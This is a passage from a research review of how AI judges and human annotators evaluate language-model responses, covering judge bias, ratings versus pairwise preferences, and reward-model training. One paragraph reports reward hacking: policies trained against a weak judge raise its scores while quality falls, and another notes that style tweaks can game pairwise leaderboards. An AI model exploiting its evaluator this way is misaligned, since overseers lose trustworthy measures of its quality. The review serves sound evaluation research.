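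Later experiments have shown that a shared judge can distort results considerably. For *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set. The same three models then judged the trained copies against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers took each copy's win rate under its teacher (the model that wrote its training responses), subtracted its average win rate under the two judges, and divided the difference by that average. If each copy won 60% of the time under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, the score would be 20%.

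Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores were 23.6% and 27.9% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini, and 16.4% and 21.9% for LLaMA paired with Gemini. They were close to zero for GPT-4o paired with LLaMA, so the bias is common but not universal. The copies had learned from text their teachers wrote, whereas Bansal and colleagues' reward models learned only from GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments of Alpaca's text, so the bias may be weaker there.

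Training against a judge can also raise that judge's scores while quality falls by another standard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with judges that did not reason before scoring. The rewards from those judges kept rising while scores from a separate, stronger judge began to fall. Reinforcement learning pushes a model much harder towards a judge's preferences than choosing among 64 responses does, but both carry the same kind of risk.

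One remedy is to evaluate with a different judge. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), several versions of a Qwen3 judge each selected the best of eight responses in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference responses. The best version led a rival by 7.6 points in creative writing. Because Claude did the scoring, the Qwen3 judge's biases could not inflate that lead directly.

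Bansal and colleagues' human evaluation has the same strength, since no human judgment went into the reward models. It is the best answer to the circularity objection, but it supports a smaller effect than the AI checks do. When people gave ratings, they did not clearly prefer the ratings-trained policy, and the 0.7-point difference is too small to independently confirm the reversal.

The AI results still suggest that the disagreements between protocols are not just noise. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and rankings had differed only by random error, the two reward models should have learned roughly the same ordering, and neither policy would have had a consistent advantage under its own protocol. Instead, each policy did better under its own protocol, which suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured somewhat different responses under its two prompts, because of either the protocol or other differences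 between the prompts.

### What a win rate can tell a reader

A model's win rate can change with the protocol even when the model and the judge stay the same. In the fine-tuning check, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the base model's win rate was 36.9% under rankings and 41.9% under ratings. The model fine-tuned with the ratings reward model won 42.0% under rankings. Comparing that figure with the base model's 41.9% under ratings would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had almost no effect.

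The order of models can change too. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, AI judges both compared submissions head to head and scored them from 1 to 5 against a rubric. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the rubric scores were 4 or higher, which made it hard to distinguish the models by score.

Head-to-head comparisons and rubric scoring agreed on which models were broadly strong or weak, but not on the finer order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across fields. If no models tied, the two methods ordered between 76% and 91% of model pairs the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top two in head-to-head comparisons in IT operations, financial analysis and social science, but fell out of the top two in all three under rubric scoring. According to the benchmark paper, such shifts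 do not by themselves identify the cause.

A large lead is therefore more likely than a small one to remain under a different protocol. With about 550 instructions, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence under either protocol that one model is better. A five-point lead is stronger evidence, unless the judge also supplied the training feedback, because the winning model may then simply have learned that judge's preferences.

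## Should one collect ratings, rankings or both?

Bansal and colleagues did not recommend one protocol over the other. Later work suggests that the choice depends on who is judging and what the judgments are for. AI judges that see two responses side by side catch small faults that they miss when scoring each response separately, but irrelevant touches of style also sway them more. For human annotators, the most direct comparison of the two protocols supports collecting both ratings and rankings.

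### Style sways AI judges more in comparisons

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a change of style could alter an AI judge's verdict. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. Each judge first chose between two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip.

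On average over the three styles, 32% to 38% of each judge's pairwise choices flipped, compared with only 9% to 10% of the preferences implied by its 1–7 scores. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not clearly flip less often.

A flip is not necessarily a mistake, because MT-Bench answers have no objectively correct order. o3-mini is stronger than several of the models whose answers it rewrote, so it may have made some answers clearer as well as more assertive. Many of the original pairwise choices may also have been close and so easy to reverse.

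The researchers' other test had objective answers. Each of its 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting rules that a program could check. One prompt asked how to pay taxes and required exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and some bullet points. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so a tie was the right answer when both responses followed every rule and differed only in style. Scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while direct comparisons tied on 2% to 7%.

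Frequent ties could also mean that the scores were insensitive, since a judge that gave every response a 6 would never flip. To check this, Tripathi and colleagues produced responses that broke one, two or three of the rules, then made them more assertive. When scoring, the two largest judges identified the better response about as reliably as before. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the worse response broke only one or two rules.

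Insensitivity therefore does not fully explain why the scores were stable, at least for clear breaches of explicit rules. MT-Bench has no such check, so part of its gap between 9% and 35% may still come from scores too coarse to reflect a change.

Developers could climb a leaderboard based on pairwise choices by making their models' answers more assertive. When Tripathi and colleagues did this to the three lowest-ranked models, those models rose steeply in the pairwise ranking. The ranking based on scores changed much less.

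### Comparisons catch faults that scores miss

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with *PERSEVALBENCH*, which tests whether AI judges can tell when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one pair of responses, the user is looking for a college and insists on online courses, but later accepts a mix of online and in-person teaching. The right response takes the change into account, while the faulty one still recommends only online programmes. The benchmark has 403 such pairs, and the researchers kept the two responses in each pair similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy.

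Five AI judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The right response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, and the two tied in 35.9%. When the judges compared the responses directly, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time, and in 90.5% of pairs they made the same choice regardless of which response came first.

These figures imply that the faulty response scored higher in only about 1% of pairs, but the two responses often received equal scores. Breaking the ties by coin toss would raise the scores' accuracy to about 81%, so most of the 26-point gap comes from ties.

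Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues warn that a judge with high pairwise accuracy may not be able to assess a response on its own, because seeing two responses side by side exposes the difference between them. When judges had to label single responses as right or faulty, the four with published results recognised between 32.0% and 66.5% of the errors. A developer monitoring an assistant in use usually has only one response to check.

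The two studies' results are consistent if comparing two responses directly magnifies whatever differs between them. In PersEvalBench the difference was mostly a real fault, while Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added a difference in style. Ordinary pairs of responses differ in both ways, so neither study alone can show which format works better on them.

### Choosing among several responses

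Landesberg also compared the two formats by recovery, which is how much of the possible improvement over a random choice a judge achieves. On the 7,000 pairs where GPT-5's scores often tied, choosing by score recovered 21.1% and choosing by direct comparison recovered 61.2%. The 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately bad raise both figures.

This advantage did not appear in a smaller test where the judge chose among four responses, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing all six possible pairs.

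| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with scores | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons did worse and used more than twice as many tokens. The exact figures are unreliable because the samples are small and GPT-5's scores recovered far more here than the 21.0% they recovered on 5,000 prompts. Still, the results show that a gain on pairs does not guarantee a gain on larger sets.

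One possible reason is that pairwise judgments can conflict, which may leave no clear winner. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of the cases they examined. The 70B version did so in 7.6%.

Scoring each response several times is another way to break ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not improve the choice. Rescoring only the top two responses when they were close gave 51.0% accuracy with about 8 queries per prompt instead of 20.

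The choice of judge mattered much more. With separate scores on the same 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible improvement and Llama-3.3-70B only 18.6%.

### A finer score from the same judge

*TrustJudge* describes a way to get more information from a single scoring query. A language model assigns a probability to every score it could give, but the usual method keeps only the score the model outputs. The TrustJudge method prompts the model for a score on a 100-point scale, averages all possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and rescales the result to the original five-point range.

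Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of scoring 80 and a 40% chance of scoring 90. It gives response B a 60% chance of scoring 80 and a 40% chance of scoring 70. The two tie on their most likely score, which is 80 for both. Their expected scores are 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 84 for A and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76 for B, so A ranks higher on that measure.

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced disagreement between scores and direct comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Using expected values on the original five-point scale achieved most of that reduction, lowering the rate to 17.1%. With GPT-4o, disagreement fell less, from 28.0% to 22.6%.

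Part of this improvement comes simply from breaking ties. A tied score always conflicts with a comparison that picks a winner, so even breaking such ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts. Agreement between the formats also doesn't make either accurate. For Llama-3.1-70B, the new scores were closer than the old ones to human-verified reference scores in only 52% of cases on the five-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale.

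There is some evidence that the finer scores help in practice. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences derived from each kind of score and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its win rate was 24.2% with the finer scores and 20.9% with the ordinary five-point scores.

### Collecting both from human annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of ratings and rankings from human annotators. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses. They rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences.

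In HelpSteer2, the gap in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference. This is compatible with the 59.4% disagreement that Bansal and colleagues found among people, because HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses when giving ratings and preferences, and so could keep the two consistent. Even so, when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

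The researchers trained several reward models on these judgments, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model's score is the percentage of prompts for which it identifies the better response, averaged over four categories.

| Training data | How the model used preference strength | RewardBench score |
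|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Not applicable | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Ignored | 91.5 |
| Preferences | As a required gap in reward | 91.5 |
| Preferences | As a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | As a weight | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the usual pairwise loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

The loss for a pair of responses is −m log σ(r_c − r_r), where m is the strength of the preference and r_c and r_r are the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses.

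If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one, so strong preferences have more influence on training. The "required gap" version instead subtracts m inside the function σ, which pushes the reward model to score the chosen response at least m points higher.

Ratings and weighted preferences performed almost equally well, and training on ratings before preferences gave the best result. Extrapolating the changes from the second stage of training afterwards raised the score to 94.1. The 0.7-point lead for using both suggests an advantage but doesn't establish one, because each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point.

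The data also contained few of the close pairs on which ratings and rankings disagree most. Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of pairs because annotators disagreed too much, and another 22% because the annotators' preferences averaged about zero. The result may not hold for pairs that are harder to judge.

The second kind of judgment also seems to add only a little in *HelpSteer3*, a later dataset in the same series. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) reports that simple preferences in this dataset contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, while scores added a modest amount. That test favours preferences, because the target was also a preference.

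### How graded preferences keep ties in use

Bansal and colleagues had to discard the ties in their AI rankings, and developers also discard weak preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, but merged the two strongest and dropped the rest.

They propose turning each grade into a number z between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, a tie 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. If d is the reward for response 1 minus the reward for response 2, the loss is

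−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

For a tie, this loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal (d = 0), and it rises to 1.13 when d = 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the reward model to give similarly good responses similar rewards. For "slightly better", the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.75, or d ≈ 1.1. For a plain "better", the loss keeps falling as d grows.

The numbers depend on annotators using the grades in a particular way, so the researchers suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. In their experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models, and including some ties helped even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

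Labelling ties as 0.5 should work best when annotators choose the ties themselves. If an AI judge's "tie" means only that its verdict changed when the responses were reordered, the label may teach the reward model that two unequal responses are equally good.

### Do annotators have a stable preference to report?

A more basic problem is that people may not have a settled preference before they are asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite decades of psychological research suggesting that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

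In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated preference reversal: people may choose option A over option B but give B the higher value when they evaluate the two numerically. If the same thing happens with chatbot responses, some disagreement between ratings and rankings arises because people form different preferences when they rate than when they rank, not because of noise or mistakes by one group of judges, so better averaging would not remove it.

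Repeating items can show whether annotators answer consistently. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people, one annotator saw the same exchange three times, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help. The annotator rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

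Inattention could explain some of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies varied with wording and content and persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. When they removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. This difference could partly be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

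Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves reward models. Both datasets use ratings, so the results do not show that rankings would be more stable.

### Matching the protocol to the purpose

The evidence modestly favours collecting ratings and graded preferences together when training a reward model on human feedback. An annotator who has read both responses can probably add a second judgment with little extra effort. Developers should use the strength of each preference in training, and repeat a small share of items to measure how stable the answers are.

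Ratings are more useful than rankings for filtering out poor responses, because a low score can be interpreted without comparing the response to others. In HelpSteer2, reward models trained on ratings typically gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The rewards from the best preference-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be interpreted only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

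To choose between two responses of similar quality, an AI judge should compare them directly, in both orders. With more candidates, scoring each one separately takes fewer judgments and may work better, especially if the developer averages repeated scores or uses expected values. The developer could then compare only the top two, though none of these studies tested that combination. Because results vary a lot with the judge and the number of candidates, it is worth testing the method on prompts for which the best response is already known.

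Separate scores are a safer way to compare models when the criteria are explicit and a developer might tune a model's style to win. Direct comparisons are more informative when most scores cluster near the top of the scale, as long as the evaluator controls for order and style. The SAGE experiments found that a fixed rubric for each question can make those comparisons more consistent. If a model leads under only one protocol, the evaluator should report both results instead of declaring a winner.
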